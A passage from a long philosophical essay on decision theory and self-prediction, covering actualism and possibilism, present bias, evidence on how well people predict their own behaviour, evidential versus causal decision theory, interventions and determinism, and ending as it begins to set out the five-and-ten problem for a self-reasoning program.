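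It matters where her certainty comes from. If she knows what she will do because she sees that ten is more than five, then she worked out what the $5 would bring her before she knew that she wouldn't take it, so her self-knowledge couldn't distort the comparison. Liu and Price think that people normally come to know what they are about to do in this way, which may be why the question feels so easy.

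But she could also be certain of her choice before she has compared the options, because she remembers always taking the larger sum or because a friend who knows her well has told her she will. Probabilities conditional on an option she is certain not to take would then be 0/0, which is undefined.

Levi and Hájek disagree about almost everything else here, but they would remove this division in similar ways. Levi favours theories that use the probability of each consequence given an option, without assigning a probability to the option itself. Hájek would treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from other probabilities. Frank Ramsey remarked in 1929, in a passage that Liu and Price quote, that someone can have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p. So the woman can be sure that she would have $5, given that she took the $5, whatever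 she thinks her chances of taking it are.

This removes the 0/0 but doesn't determine what number should replace it. The man who thinks he would take the $10 only if it were counterfeit can also have a basic conditional probability. He is nearly certain that he would end up with nothing, given that he took the $10. That credence violates no rule of probability, so he could give up all his option-credences and still take the $5.

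## Should I count on what I will do later?

The woman with the two bills doesn't need to know what she will do next, because the money is hers once she picks it up. But many choices help only if the chooser does something later, as joining a gym helps only someone who goes. To work out what joining would do for her, a person has to predict whether she will go, which she isn't deciding yet. So even a philosopher who thinks she can't predict the choice she is making now could accept that she can predict her later ones.

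### Professor Procrastinate

*Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) made the standard example well known. Professor Procrastinate has been invited to review a friend's new book. As Baker retells the story in *Knowing Yourself*, the friend thinks clearly but writes murkily, and the professor would bring out points that other reviewers would miss. But he knows that if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it, even though nothing would stop him from writing it. Having no review at all would be the worst outcome.

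With invented values for the friend, the choice looks like this:

```
Accept  ---+--- writes the review          10
           |
           +--- never writes it             0

Decline ------- someone else reviews it     6
```

*Actualism* is the view that he ought to choose the act that would lead to the best result, given what he would do afterwards. Accepting would lead to a result worth 0 and declining to one worth 6, so he ought to decline. *Possibilism* is the view that he ought to choose the act that belongs to the best series of acts he could perform. He could accept and then write, which is worth 10, so he ought to accept.

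The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains that the two sides can agree about everything the professor is able to do. They can also agree that he won't write the review. They disagree about whether "accept and write" should count when he decides how to answer the invitation.

### What is wrong with each answer

Possibilism can require someone to do what will bring about the worst outcome. Baker adapts a case of Jennie Louise's about Sarah, who is in the control room of a power plant during an emergency. She can save everyone by pulling a lever and briefly holding it down. A spider is on the lever, and she is afraid of spiders, though she could still hold on. But if she pulled it, she would in fact let go and run, and everyone would die. If she presses an alarm button instead, half the people survive. Possibilism implies that she ought to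 pull the lever.

Possibilists such as Patricia Greenspan and Michael Zimmerman reply that Sarah also has a conditional obligation. She ought to pull the lever and hold it, but given that she won't hold it, she ought to press the button. Fred Feldman adds that a friend should tell someone like the professor to decline, even though that advice is false. He compares this with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If the child ought to turn right and lives depend on it, nobody should tell him to turn right.

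These replies seem weaker when the choice has nothing to do with morality. Christopher Woodard imagines a woman who would benefit from a trip but is afraid of flying. If she bought a plane ticket, she wouldn't board the plane. It is hard to believe this is irrelevant to whether she should buy the ticket. Baker similarly says that people who overeat shouldn't keep junk food at home, even if they could gain something by keeping it there and resisting it.

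The main objection to actualism is that it lets people use their own bad character as an excuse. Baker uses Sarah's case here too, and thinks Sarah can't justify leaving half her co-workers to die by saying that she would otherwise have chosen to let them all die. In a more extreme example from the encyclopedia's entry, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he is free to kill nobody on either day. According to actualism, he ought to kill someone today, only because he is willing to kill ten tomorrow.

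Actualism also seems to give the professor two duties he can't both fulfil. He ought to decline, because accepting would lead to 0. But if we compare whole sequences of acts, he ought to accept and write, because that would lead to 10. Jackson and Pargetter accept both claims but deny that he has to violate a duty. If he did accept and write, it would be true that he would write after accepting, so he would never have had a duty to decline.

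This reply depends on there being a definite fact about what he would do. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post about their paper, considers the case where he is only very likely to fail. If the chance of his writing the review is 5%, accepting is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, far less than 6. Even if he accepts and does write it, the odds were against it, so he still had a duty to decline. The post concludes that this is his only duty, and that he would breach it by accepting and writing the review, even though that would be welcome.

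Baker thinks both views have absurd consequences because ordinary morality is inconsistent. We believe people have decisive reason to avoid situations where they will do wrong, and that decisive reasons justify what we do. We also believe nobody can justify a wrong act by saying that she would otherwise have freely done something worse. These beliefs can't all be true in a case like Sarah's.

Much of this disagreement is about duty and blame, which matter less to someone who only wants to know what accepting would lead to. The actualist's answer is correct as a forecast, and possibilists don't deny that. They doubt whether the professor may use the forecast when he controls whether it comes true.

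### What can he settle now?

Several proposals between the two views depend on *when* it is up to him. Holly Smith, who had invented the original version of Professor Procrastinate in 1978, used another example in the same essay to show that some self-predictions don't belong in a decision at all. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. She is about to change lanes, which is illegal there, and she isn't going to speed up. Her options, from best to worst, are:

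1. Stay in lane and keep the same speed.
2. Change lanes and speed up.
3. Change lanes and keep the same speed, as she is about to do.
4. Stay in lane and speed up, which means hitting the truck.

If Jones takes it as given that she will change lanes, she should speed up, since the second option is better than the third. If she takes it as given that she won't speed up, she should stay in her lane, since the first is better than the third. If she follows both pieces of advice, she speeds up in her lane and hits the truck. Smith concludes that Jones shouldn't hold fixed anything that she is freely doing at that moment, and should compare complete options instead.

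Future acts are different, because deciding on them now may not be enough to make them happen. According to *securitism*, a view Douglas Portmore has defended, a later act counts as part of an option only if the person could now form an intention that would lead her to do it. In one version of the story, the professor wouldn't write the review no matter what he decided today, so he should decline. In another, he would write it if he sincerely decided today to accept and write, but he won't decide that because he means to make a false promise. In this version he should accept and write, and his bad intention doesn't excuse him, because he could change it now.

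Securitism seems the best answer for someone who is actually choosing. It treats her later act as a fact only to the extent that she can't settle it now. Travis Timmerman and Jean-Paul Vessel object that it still excuses people whose characters are so bad that they wouldn't keep to any decision they could make today. That is a serious objection to securitism as a theory of duty, but a much weaker one to securitism as a method of planning.

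Another response is to use more than one "ought". Michael McKinsey ranks the lives a person could live. On his view, her first duty is to live the best one. If she won't, she has a secondary duty to live the second-best, and so on down the ranking. Timmerman favours hybridism, on which a practical "ought" allows for a person's failings. In this practical sense, she sometimes ought to do a wrong act now to prevent a worse one later, but the act is still just as wrong.

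### Planning around a later self

The same problem appears in the theory of rational choice, even when no one has a moral duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes cases in which a series of choices serves a person badly even though each choice seems to suit her concerns. One common cause is *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is available immediately.

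Collins, in *Sophisticated present bias*, describes someone who can have $100 next week or $110 in two weeks. This person multiplies the value of money by 0.95 for each week of delay, and by another 0.95 if it isn't available immediately. Suppose she can change her mind next week.

| | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 | 110 × 0.95 × 0.95² = 94.31 |
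| Next week | 100 | 110 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 99.28 |

Today she prefers to wait for the $110, but next week she will prefer the $100. If she is naive, she plans to wait but then takes the $100.

A *sophisticated* chooser reasons backwards. She works out what she will prefer at the last choice, then takes that as given when she makes the earlier one. So she knows that a plan to wait would really get her the $100, which is worth 90.25 to her today. She would pay up to about $4, the difference between 94.31 and 90.25, for someone to hold her to the longer wait.

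Edward McClennen developed the idea of a *resolute* chooser at length in 1990. Such a chooser decides today to wait and then waits because that was her plan. She gets the $110 without paying anyone to hold her to it. But next week she has to turn down $100 that she then values slightly more than the $110, and critics ask why an old plan should outweigh what she wants at that point. Defenders answer that the plan is part of her situation and gives her a reason to wait that she would otherwise lack.

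Being resolute can mean that a person is *able* to bind herself by deciding, or that she thinks she *ought* to carry out a plan once she has made it. Only the ability changes the prediction of what she will do. If the professor reliably does what he resolves to do, a sophisticated chooser in his position would predict that he will write the review, and would accept the invitation. Otherwise, thinking that he ought to carry out his plans won't get the review written. So sophisticated and resolute choosers need not disagree about the invitation once they know how reliable his resolutions are.

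In the tree, accepting is worth 10p, where p is the probability that he writes the review after accepting. This is more than 6 only if p is above 0.6. He therefore needs a fairly good estimate of p, but people tend to overestimate such probabilities.

### How good are people's predictions about themselves?

*The road to failure is paved with good intentions*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers, describes a telephone survey in which people named a household task or leisure activity they wanted to complete within three months, such as painting the living room or taking a weekend away. On average, they gave themselves a two-thirds chance of doing it. When the researchers called back three months later, 31% had done it. Shoppers leaving a hardware store also overestimated how likely they were to finish their projects within a month.

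An error of this size would reverse the professor's decision. With a two-thirds chance of writing the review, accepting is worth about 6.7, so he should accept. With a 31% chance it is worth 3.1, and he should decline.

Derek Koehler and Connie Poon proposed in 2006 that when people predict what they will do, they start from how strongly they intend to do it and give that intention too much weight. This explanation applies best to acts that people are committed to and largely control. Possibilists think the professor is entitled to count on writing the review because writing it is under his control, but that control may also make him overconfident that he will.

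People in Poon, Koehler and Buehler's research acknowledged that circumstances could affect whether they carried out an intention, but still gave the intention too much weight. The researchers couldn't make the predictions more accurate with a statistical model that gave more weight to the obstacles people foresaw. They found little support for the idea that people simply fail to think of what might get in the way, so telling the professor to think harder about his busy term may not help him much.

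Overconfidence also makes people less likely to use things that would help them follow through. *Good Intentions, Optimistic Self-Predictions, and Missed Opportunities* (2010) reports evidence that people underuse ways of turning an intention into action because they underestimate how much difference these make. In later experiments, participants generally benefited from a reminder and would take a free one, but they weren't willing to pay for one, though someone who knew how often she forgot things would have been.

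Intentions still help predict what people do. Prestwich (2015), in *Implementation intentions*, reports a review by Paschal Sheeran that combined 422 studies with 82,107 participants. On average, intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in what people did. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53, which is strong by the standards of psychology.

However, it may overstate what a *new* intention can do. A woman who intends to exercise may already have free mornings and a habit of running, so her intention is partly a sign of things that would lead her to exercise anyway. To learn what the intention itself causes, an experimenter has to change it. Thomas Webb and Sheeran combined 47 experiments that did this and found that a medium-to-large change in intentions led to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. A resolute chooser relies on this causal effect, so she should be cautious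 about judging it from how often people with strong intentions succeed.

### Are other people easier to predict?

People typically think they are more likely than their peers to be generous or kind. They can't all be right. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, investigated whether people are too cynical about their peers or too charitable about themselves. According to an article in The Psychologist on this line of research, people predict their peers' behavior more accurately than their own. They seem to understand how people in general behave but expect to be exceptions.

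The professor could correct for this by asking how many colleagues with his workload and record would deliver the review, and starting from that figure. The colleagues who never delivered presumably had sincere intentions too, though he might resist the comparison because he can see only his own.

The finding doesn't show that outsiders' judgement should entirely replace people's own. Someone can be right about how a group will behave on average without knowing which members will do what, and a person may have information about herself that nobody else has. Osberg (1986) points to a series of reviews that all suggested psychologists could predict behaviour better by paying more attention to people's own assessments and predictions than by relying on traditional methods. People's predictions can be too optimistic and still help to show who will succeed. If everyone's estimate is 30 points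 too high, the people with the highest estimates are still the most likely to succeed.

### Predictions that change the later act

Predicting a later act can also affect whether the person performs it. Psychologists use the term question-behaviour effect for the way that asking people about their future behaviour can change it. In 2006, Williams, Block and Fitzsimons found such effects for exercise and drug use. The effects were stronger among people who exercised or used drugs at least once after being asked, which might mean that the question mostly encouraged people who would have done so anyway. But this comparison is risky, because if the question also persuaded some people to start, it changed who was in that group.

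If saying "I will" makes you more likely to act, an overoptimistic prediction becomes less wrong when you say it. Suppose the professor has a 31% chance of writing the review if he makes no prediction, and telling his friend "you'll have it by June" raises this to 50%. Accepting is then worth 5, which is still less than the 6 for declining. He would need a promise that raised the chance above 60%, and he would have to judge its effect without the optimism that made him want to accept.

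Pessimism could likewise make failure more likely, as with Vavova's marathon runner, who may fail because she expects to. This gives the professor good reason to estimate his chances of delivering while he is still considering the invitation, when he needs to know them. Once he has accepted, it is more useful to plan how to improve them.

### Changing the act without changing the person

The professor should rely on his prediction that he would never write the review. The woman with the two bills was still right to ignore her thought that she would have to be blind, even though it was also a prediction about herself.

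The causal models from the firing squad example show the difference. Write D for whether the professor is diligent, A for whether he accepts and W for whether he writes the review, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Suppose that he is sensible enough to accept only if he is diligent, and that he writes the review only if he has accepted and is diligent:

A = D, W = A × D

In fact he isn't diligent, so he declines. There are several ways to imagine that he accepts.

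| | Diligent | Accepts | Writes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | no | no | no | 6 |
| Intervene on accepting | no | yes | no | 0 |
| Intervene on accepting and on writing | no | yes | yes | 10 |
| Backtrack from accepting | yes | yes | yes | 10 |

An actualist imagines changing only whether the professor accepts, and lets his character determine whether he then writes the review. A possibilist stipulates both accepting and writing, which is legitimate only if the professor can settle both now. When the professor backtracks, he reasons, "I'd only accept if I had become reliable, so if I accepted, the review would get written." This is the same mistake as "I'd have to be blind", except that the change he imagines in himself is flattering.

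When the woman imagined a different act, she still assumed she was the same person, with good eyes and an ordinary liking for money. She could leave her character out of the calculation only because nothing she did after picking up a bill affected how much she got.

Now suppose the $5 is cash, but the $10 is a rebate she has to claim by posting a form within three months. She fully intends to post it. If she is as reliable as the people in the telephone survey, the rebate is worth 0.31 × $10 = $3.10 to her, and she should take the $5.

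## How does decision theory separate the act from the person who chooses it?

Someone who is choosing can multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the results, whether the choice involves a rebate, a cold bath or a sealed box. The two main decision theories agree on this method but disagree about which probability to use.

Evidential decision theory uses the probability of an outcome given the act:

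value of A = Σ P(O | A) × V(O)

The sign Σ means adding up over every outcome O, and V(O) is how good O is. Causal decision theory has several versions. The simplest, which Gibbard and Harper published in 1978, uses the probability of an "if" sentence instead:

value of A = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

Here A □→ O means "if she did A, O would happen".

In the cold-bath example, a strong heart is worth 100 and a bath subtracts 1. The evidential formula, which takes the bath as a sign of her heart's condition, gives 79 for bathing and 20 for staying dry. The causal value of bathing depends on the probability that she would have a strong heart if she bathed. Lewis's rule keeps the past as it was, so that conditional is true exactly when her heart is already strong, which has a probability of 0.5. The causal values are therefore 49 for bathing and 50 for staying dry, the same as for an intervention.

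In Newcomb's problem, "If I took both boxes, I would get $1,001,000" is true exactly when the million is already in the closed box. The causal formula therefore favours taking both boxes by $1,000, while the evidential formula favours taking only the closed one. Kment (2023), in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, sets out an argument for taking both boxes that goes back to Nozick. If the agent could see into the closed box, she would take both boxes whatever she saw. She already knows this, so it seems odd to choose differently just because she can't see inside.

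The causal formula ranks acts by how good the world would be if you performed them, which can differ from how much good they cause. In another of Kment's examples, pressing a button will make the world better tomorrow, but if you don't press yours, Mary will certainly press hers later, with the same effect. Pressing would cause the improvement, yet you have no reason to press. The formula correctly ranks pressing no higher than not pressing, because the world would improve either way. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Hedden concludes from such cases that a theory based on "if" sentences is different from causal decision theory and better, although philosophers have traditionally treated it as a form of causal decision theory.

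### Cutting the graph

The causal formula doesn't explain how to find the probability of an "if" sentence. A causal graph provides a method. For the cold bath, the graph looks like this before and after the cut:

```
People in general:    heart ---> bath ---> discomfort
                        |
                        +------> health

Someone choosing:     heart      bath ---> discomfort
                        |
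                        +------> health
```

In the first graph, the probability that a person has a strong heart and bathes is P(strong) × P(bath | strong) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Cutting the arrow into the bath removes the second factor, leaves the first at 0.5, and sets the bath to whichever value she is considering. The arrow out of the bath stays, so the discomfort still counts against bathing.

Someone imagining a different choice should keep every fact that the act doesn't affect, including later ones. Kment adapts an example of Dorothy Edgington's in which someone turns down lottery ticket 17, and then 17 wins. If he had bought it, he would have won, because buying a ticket doesn't affect the draw. It sounds false, though, to say that 17 would still have won if the company had used a second, identical machine, because the choice of machine is among the causes of the result.

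The cut is most useful when someone is certain what she will do. Suppose a woman tosses a coin to decide whether to bathe, it comes up "bathe", and she always obeys the coin. The evidential value of staying dry is then 0/0, because she is certain not to do it. After the cut, staying dry is still worth 50 and bathing is worth 49, so she can see that bathing is slightly worse even though she is certain to do it.

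The figure stays at 50 because the coin gives her no evidence about her heart. If she were certain to bathe because she knows she is the type who does, her probability of a strong heart would already be 0.8, and the two values would be 80 and 79. Bathing lowers the value by 1 in both cases, so the comparison doesn't depend on why she is certain.

However, this method needs a complete graph, including what happens to someone who stays dry. If everyone always bathed, no record of their behaviour could supply that. Someone also has to mark which part of the graph is the act and draw the arrows in the right direction. The cut would help the man who takes the $5 only if his arrow ran from "the ten is counterfeit" to "I take the ten". If he draws it the other way, as though taking a bill could make it counterfeit, the cut leaves the arrow in place.

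### Does she already know what the act would show?

Some philosophers think that evidential decision theory gives the same advice without any cutting. Presumably a strong heart leads people to bathe by making them like cold water, and a person can usually tell what she likes. Suppose that 90% of people with strong hearts like cold water, and 10% of everyone else. A woman who notices that she likes it should raise her probability of a strong heart from 0.5 to 0.9. Suppose also that whether people who like cold water go in depends on things unrelated to their hearts, such as how far they live from a lake. Then going in tells her nothing more about her heart:

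- Evidential value of bathing, for someone who knows she likes it: 0.9 × 100 − 1 = 89
- Evidential value of staying dry: 0.9 × 100 = 90

A woman who knows that she dislikes cold water gets 9 and 10, so she should stay dry too. This is the *tickle defence*, named after the urge, or "tickle", a person can feel before she acts. Once she has taken the urge into account, the act gives her no further news. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, names Ellery Eells and Huw Price as prominent defenders of it. In Newcomb's problem, they would say that the being based its prediction on something like her leaning towards one box or two. If she can feel that leaning, she already has the news, and taking the second box can't make it worse.

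The defence depends on what she can notice. Stern says it is now widely accepted that the defence fails in some cases, for example when she learns that the predictor also considered whether she would follow through on her inclination. She can't feel in advance whether she will. The cold-water students are also a problem for the defence, since many apparently didn't notice that they were trying.

Too much self-knowledge is also a problem for the tickle defence. If a woman knew every desire and habit that leads to her choice, she could work out what she was going to do, and the evidential value of the other option would again be 0/0. So the defence suits someone who knows her desires well but can't yet tell what she will choose.

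### Is a choice an intervention?

Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of the dispute between the two theories is misplaced. They think both sides could use the evidential formula and disagree only about which event to put into it. It could be the event that she bathes, or it could be an intervention that makes her bathe. To represent the intervention, we add it to the graph as a separate cause of the bath:

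```
heart ---> bath <--- intervention
```

Meek and Glymour rely on a standard principle of causal modelling, the *Causal Markov Condition*. It implies that two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or we already know something about an effect they have in common. None of these holds between the intervention and the heart, so the probability of a strong heart given an intervention to bathe is 0.5, and the evidential formula gives 49. If we instead use only the fact that she bathes, the same formula gives 79. Meek and Glymour conclude that the theories differ over whether someone who decides is intervening. In a passage Stern quotes in *Decision and Intervention*, they write that the difference "does not turn on any difference in normative principles".

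This seems right about the cold bath, and Hagmayer and Sloman's experiments suggest that people often treat their choices this way. Newcomb's problem is harder. As Stern points out, the being reliably predicts people who face the boxes, and someone facing them has no grounds for thinking herself an exception, so she has no reason to believe she is intervening. A defender of taking both boxes can answer that only interventions are genuine choices and that advice about choosing applies only to genuine choices. But then she has to follow advice meant for a situation she doesn't believe she is in.

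The independence also breaks down if she has information about the future. In Stern's example, a pregnant woman has learned from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause low birth weight, and so can a much more dangerous genetic condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of babies have the condition, that smoking and the condition each always cause low weight, and that nothing else does. If the woman doesn't smoke, her baby certainly has the condition. If she takes up smoking, that explains the low weight, and the probability of the condition is only 10%. An intervention to smoke would therefore be very good news about the baby's genes, even though smoking can't change them.

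*Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock, 2015) revisits Meek and Glymour's proposal and extends it to unusual situations, such as those involving crystal balls and time travellers. According to *Decision and foreknowledge*, Hitchcock's theory differs from orthodox causal decision theory only when a person has foreknowledge, meaning knowledge of a future event that the event itself has caused.

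### Can we do without interventions?

Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that the technical meaning of "intervention" is easy to confuse with the ordinary one. Anybody who makes a choice intervenes in the ordinary sense, but an intervention in a causal model needs a cause of the act that is independent of the act's other causes, and there may not be one. For example, an agent's character might completely determine what she does in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor might make mistakes only because it can't see her character clearly. A robot's program presumably determines what it does, yet robots still have decisions to make.

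Even if an act can have a cause independent of the person's character, that cause may be the wrong thing to consider. Schwarz imagines that random electromagnetic fluctuations in someone's muscles sometimes make her take one box regardless of her character. A fluctuation technically counts as an intervention, but she has no control over it, so nobody should decide how many boxes to take by asking how well people do when fluctuations move their muscles.

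Schwarz also develops a counterexample of Stern's that can be adapted to the cold bath. Suppose a woman doesn't know which of two towns she comes from. In the first, 90% of people have strong hearts and 90% freely decide to bathe. In the second, both figures are 10%. Within each town, the decision has nothing to do with the heart. But if the towns are equally likely and she decides to bathe, she has a 90% chance of coming from the first one, so

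P(strong | decides to bathe) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Deciding to bathe is then worth 81 and deciding to stay dry is worth 18. She has treated her choice as an intervention, but she still bathes because doing so would be good news, this time about where she was born.

To avoid this, Stern calculates the values separately for each causal hypothesis and then averages them, using how likely she thinks each hypothesis is before she decides:

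| | First town | Second town | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathe | 89 | 9 | 49 |
| Stay dry | 90 | 10 | 50 |

Schwarz points out that this makes the interventions unnecessary. We can divide the possibilities by the state of her heart instead of by town. With a strong heart she gets 99 from bathing and 100 from staying dry, and with a weak heart she gets −1 and 0. Staying dry is better by 1 in each case, and so also on average, and we don't have to assume that her choice has no causes. In Newcomb's problem, the two cases are a full box and an empty one. Schwarz notes that this is more or less the decision theory that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms had proposed by the early 1980s.

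Unlike interventions, Schwarz's formula doesn't by itself give a value to an act she is certain not to perform. Within each case, it uses the ordinary probability of an outcome given the act, so if she is certain to bathe, the value of staying dry is 0/0 in every case. The problem goes away if each hypothesis specifies what every act would lead to, including acts she won't perform. Lewis's hypotheses do this, because they consist of "if" sentences. But this approach assumes that she already has the action counterfactuals and only has to decide how likely each set of them is.

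In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to rescue Meek and Glymour's idea by suggesting that when someone makes a genuine choice, the objective chance of each option must be equal until she decides. In the example of the two towns, she would then be as likely to decide to bathe in one as in the other, so she would learn nothing from her decision about where she comes from. Stern finds the view attractive because it solves several problems at once, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it is true. The view is hard to reconcile with the case of a waiter who knows from long experience that a customer will almost certainly order the red.

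### When the past and the laws settle the act

So far, the advice has been to vary the act and hold fixed whatever it doesn't affect. Nobody can affect the past or the laws of nature, so the agent should hold both fixed. But Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism* that if the laws are deterministic, she can't hold both fixed and still vary her choice.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has used this to construct bets in which causal decision theory seems to give terrible advice. In Kment's version of one bet, a woman is certain that determinism is true and has to decide whether to raise her arm. Her winnings depend on the truth of G, the statement that the state of the universe yesterday at noon and the actual laws of nature together guarantee that she won't raise it.

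| | G is true | G is false |
|---|---|---|
| She raises her arm | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| She keeps it down | wins $1 | loses $10 |

G is about the past and the laws, so she can't influence it. The causal formula therefore uses the same probability for G, call it p, whichever act she considers:

- Raising her arm: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Keeping it down: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising her arm is $9 better for any value of p. But she knows in advance that if she raises it, G was false and she loses $1, and if she keeps it down, G was true and she wins $1. The $10 that makes raising her arm look attractive depends on a combination of act and truth value for G that can't occur.

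Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, accept that she should keep her arm down and try to save causal decision theory by restricting it. On their proposal, she first ignores any combination of an act and a state of the world that she knows would break a law of nature. She then rescales the probabilities of the remaining combinations so that they add up to 1, and applies the causal formula to them. Here, raising her arm can only lose $1 and keeping it down can only win $1. They think it is wishful to count a prize that she could win only if the laws were different, even if it is true that she would win it. In Newcomb's problem she doesn't know of any combination that would break a law, so they think she should still take both boxes. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that their theory recommends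 this in every version of the problem.

Kment objects that Sandgren and Williamson's restriction doesn't work in every case. Suppose a coin tossed yesterday had a 40% chance of landing heads. If an agent raises her arm now, she wins $1 if G is true or the coin landed heads. If she keeps it down, she wins $1 if G is true and the coin landed tails. Kment argues that because the laws of nature allow her to win or lose with either act, their theory rules nothing out and implies that she should raise her arm. Yet if she raises it, G is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, a 40% chance. If she keeps it down, G is true and she has a 60% chance of winning.

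Joyce defends the original advice in a similar bet. He thinks that if the past and the laws of nature settle what an agent does, she isn't really choosing, so she should compare her options on the assumption that they don't settle it. Kment answers with another bet. A woman who is nearly sure that determinism is true can bet on it, which pays $1 million if it is true and nothing if it is false, or against it, which costs her $1 million if it is true and pays $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, she should ignore the possibility of determinism and bet against it to win the $1.

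Kment's own theory combines the two formulas. She should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is *compatible* with everything her decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. If these leave both acts open, the assumption adds nothing and she gets the causal value. If determinism is true, the only compatible act is the one she performs. Assuming that an act is compatible then amounts to assuming that she performs it, so she gets the evidential value. If she isn't sure about determinism, she takes a weighted average:

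value of A = d × (evidential value, given determinism) + (1 − d) × (causal value, given no determinism)

Here d is how likely she thinks it is that the past and the laws settle the matter, assuming that A is compatible with them.

Kment's theory gives the right answer in Ahmed's bet, but it has a strange consequence for Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent thinks the million is as likely as not to be there, and she comes to believe that the past gives one of her acts a 99% chance, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. Taking both boxes remains better, at $501,000 against $500,000 for taking one. But once she is certain that the past settles her act completely, the values jump to the evidential ones, $11,000 for both boxes and $990,000 for one. Kment replies that the jump is unsurprising, because an act remains possible until its chance falls to zero. That explains the jump, but it still seems odd that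 her choice of boxes should depend on whether physics leaves her a one-in-ten-thousand chance of acting otherwise.

Both repairs also have difficulty with the case of the woman with the two bills. Suppose she is certain of determinism and certain that she will take the $10. On Kment's theory, she has to evaluate taking the $5 on an assumption that has a probability of zero, so she again has to divide 0 by 0 unless she treats conditional probabilities as basic. On Sandgren and Williamson's theory, every outcome of taking the $5 would break a law, so no outcomes remain to average. This hardly matters for her, but it does for the man who is certain he will take the $5. Sandgren and Williamson permit an act only if at least one of its combinations survives the first step. For him, no combination that includes taking the $10 would survive, so their rule seems to forbid him to take the $10.

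### Keeping the past and the laws anyway

A second case of Ahmed's raises a different problem. A scientist is almost sure that a certain deterministic theory is true. She must either affirm or deny the theory, and she cares only about saying something true. She should obviously affirm it. But suppose the theory is true and she affirms it. On Lewis's account, if she had denied it, a small violation of its laws would have occurred just beforehand, so the theory would have been false and her denial correct. Williamson and Sandgren (2021) show in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* that "I would be right if I denied it" is therefore at least as probable as "I would be right if I affirmed it". Causal decision theory thus permits her to deny a theory that she firmly believes.

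Williamson and Sandgren's first solution is to imagine the agent acting differently with the same past and the same laws, even if together these rule out what she does. The imagined world is then impossible, but the impossibility can be confined to one part of it. They use an example from the philosopher Daniel Nolan to show that some impossible worlds are closer to ours than others. A world just like ours except that Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle is much closer than one where every statement is true. Gallow also offers an account of counterfactuals on which both the past and the laws would have been the same.

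This is close to what the woman with the two bills seems to do. She imagines the same eyes, the same past and the same physics, with the other bill in her hand, and doesn't ask whether they are consistent. This gives the right answer for the scientist, but it doesn't help with Ahmed's first bet. If G is true and we keep it true while we imagine the woman raising her arm, she wins $10, which is the thought that misled her. Ignoring the inconsistency does no harm in everyday choices, because nobody pays us according to whether the past made us do what we did.

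In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga describes a further conflict. Causal decision theorists want to affirm a deterministic theory they believe and also to take both boxes in every problem like Newcomb's, but many existing decision theories can't allow both. Fusco challenges a key assumption in Elga's proof. Cases like these are far from ordinary life, but they show that "keep whatever the act doesn't affect" is an incomplete instruction, since the facts being kept may rule out the act.

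### What exactly is she choosing?

All of these calculations assume that we know what the options are. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) shows that even "I raise my arms" may be the wrong way to describe an option. Schwarz is almost certain that he could raise his arms if he wanted to, but he leaves a tiny probability that his muscles have stopped working or that he is an armless brain in a vat. If he raises his arms, neither is true. So if "I raise my arms" is one of his options, its value is higher under both the evidential and the causal formula because it rules out those horrible possibilities. A person who hates the thought of paralysis would then have a reason to keep raising their arms just to rule it out.

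The natural response is that she chooses a decision, or an attempt, and her body's movement results from it. She could decide to raise her arms even if she had none. In the graph, we would cut the arrows into the decision and keep the arrow from the decision to the movement, along with anything that might prevent the movement.

Schwarz thinks this is on the right track but still not enough. He borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which an experienced marksman aims at a distant target and adjusts his hold on the rifle as the wind changes. The marksman controls thousands of slightly different joint positions. The description "he decides to hit the target" fits all of them, so it doesn't pick out the one he chose. A description precise enough to do so would list angles and forces he has never thought about. He could also be unsure exactly what he had decided, just as he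 can be unsure what his arms are doing.

Another of Schwarz's examples is closer to the woman with the two bills. Someone will get a reward if her eyes close unintentionally and a punishment if she closes them on purpose. She sensibly decides to keep them open. Given that decision, if they did close, it would most likely be unintentional, which makes "my eyes close" look like an excellent option even though she can't choose to close them unintentionally.

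The description "I take the $5" is open to the same mistake. A woman who wants money would most likely end up with the $5 by misreading the bills, so if she evaluates the act under that description, she also imagines having bad eyesight. The description "I decide to take the $5, knowing what it is" rules out misreading, but she might still conclude that she would have to have stopped caring about money.

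Schwarz proposes that a model of a rational agent should include a special set of options that don't describe anything. Each one corresponds to a decision the agent can make, as a numbered command might correspond to a robot's movement. The agent can have beliefs about what would follow from command 2, but the command itself contains no information about blindness, motives or even arms. The woman therefore has much less to explain when she imagines choosing it. The proposal doesn't help an agent that can work out from its own program that it will never issue command 2, because the agent can still draw conclusions from that fact.

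## Why can a program that reasons about itself end up taking the $5?

An agent that can read its own program may be able to prove which action it will take. Ordinary logic then lets it prove strange things about the actions it won't take. Demski and Garrabrant show this with the *five-and-ten problem*, in which a program that can prove facts about its own behaviour chooses between $5 and $10.

### The two programs

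One program plays the part of the universe. It pays the agent whatever the agent picks.

```
Universe:
    if Agent returns 10, return 10
    if Agent returns 5, return 5
```

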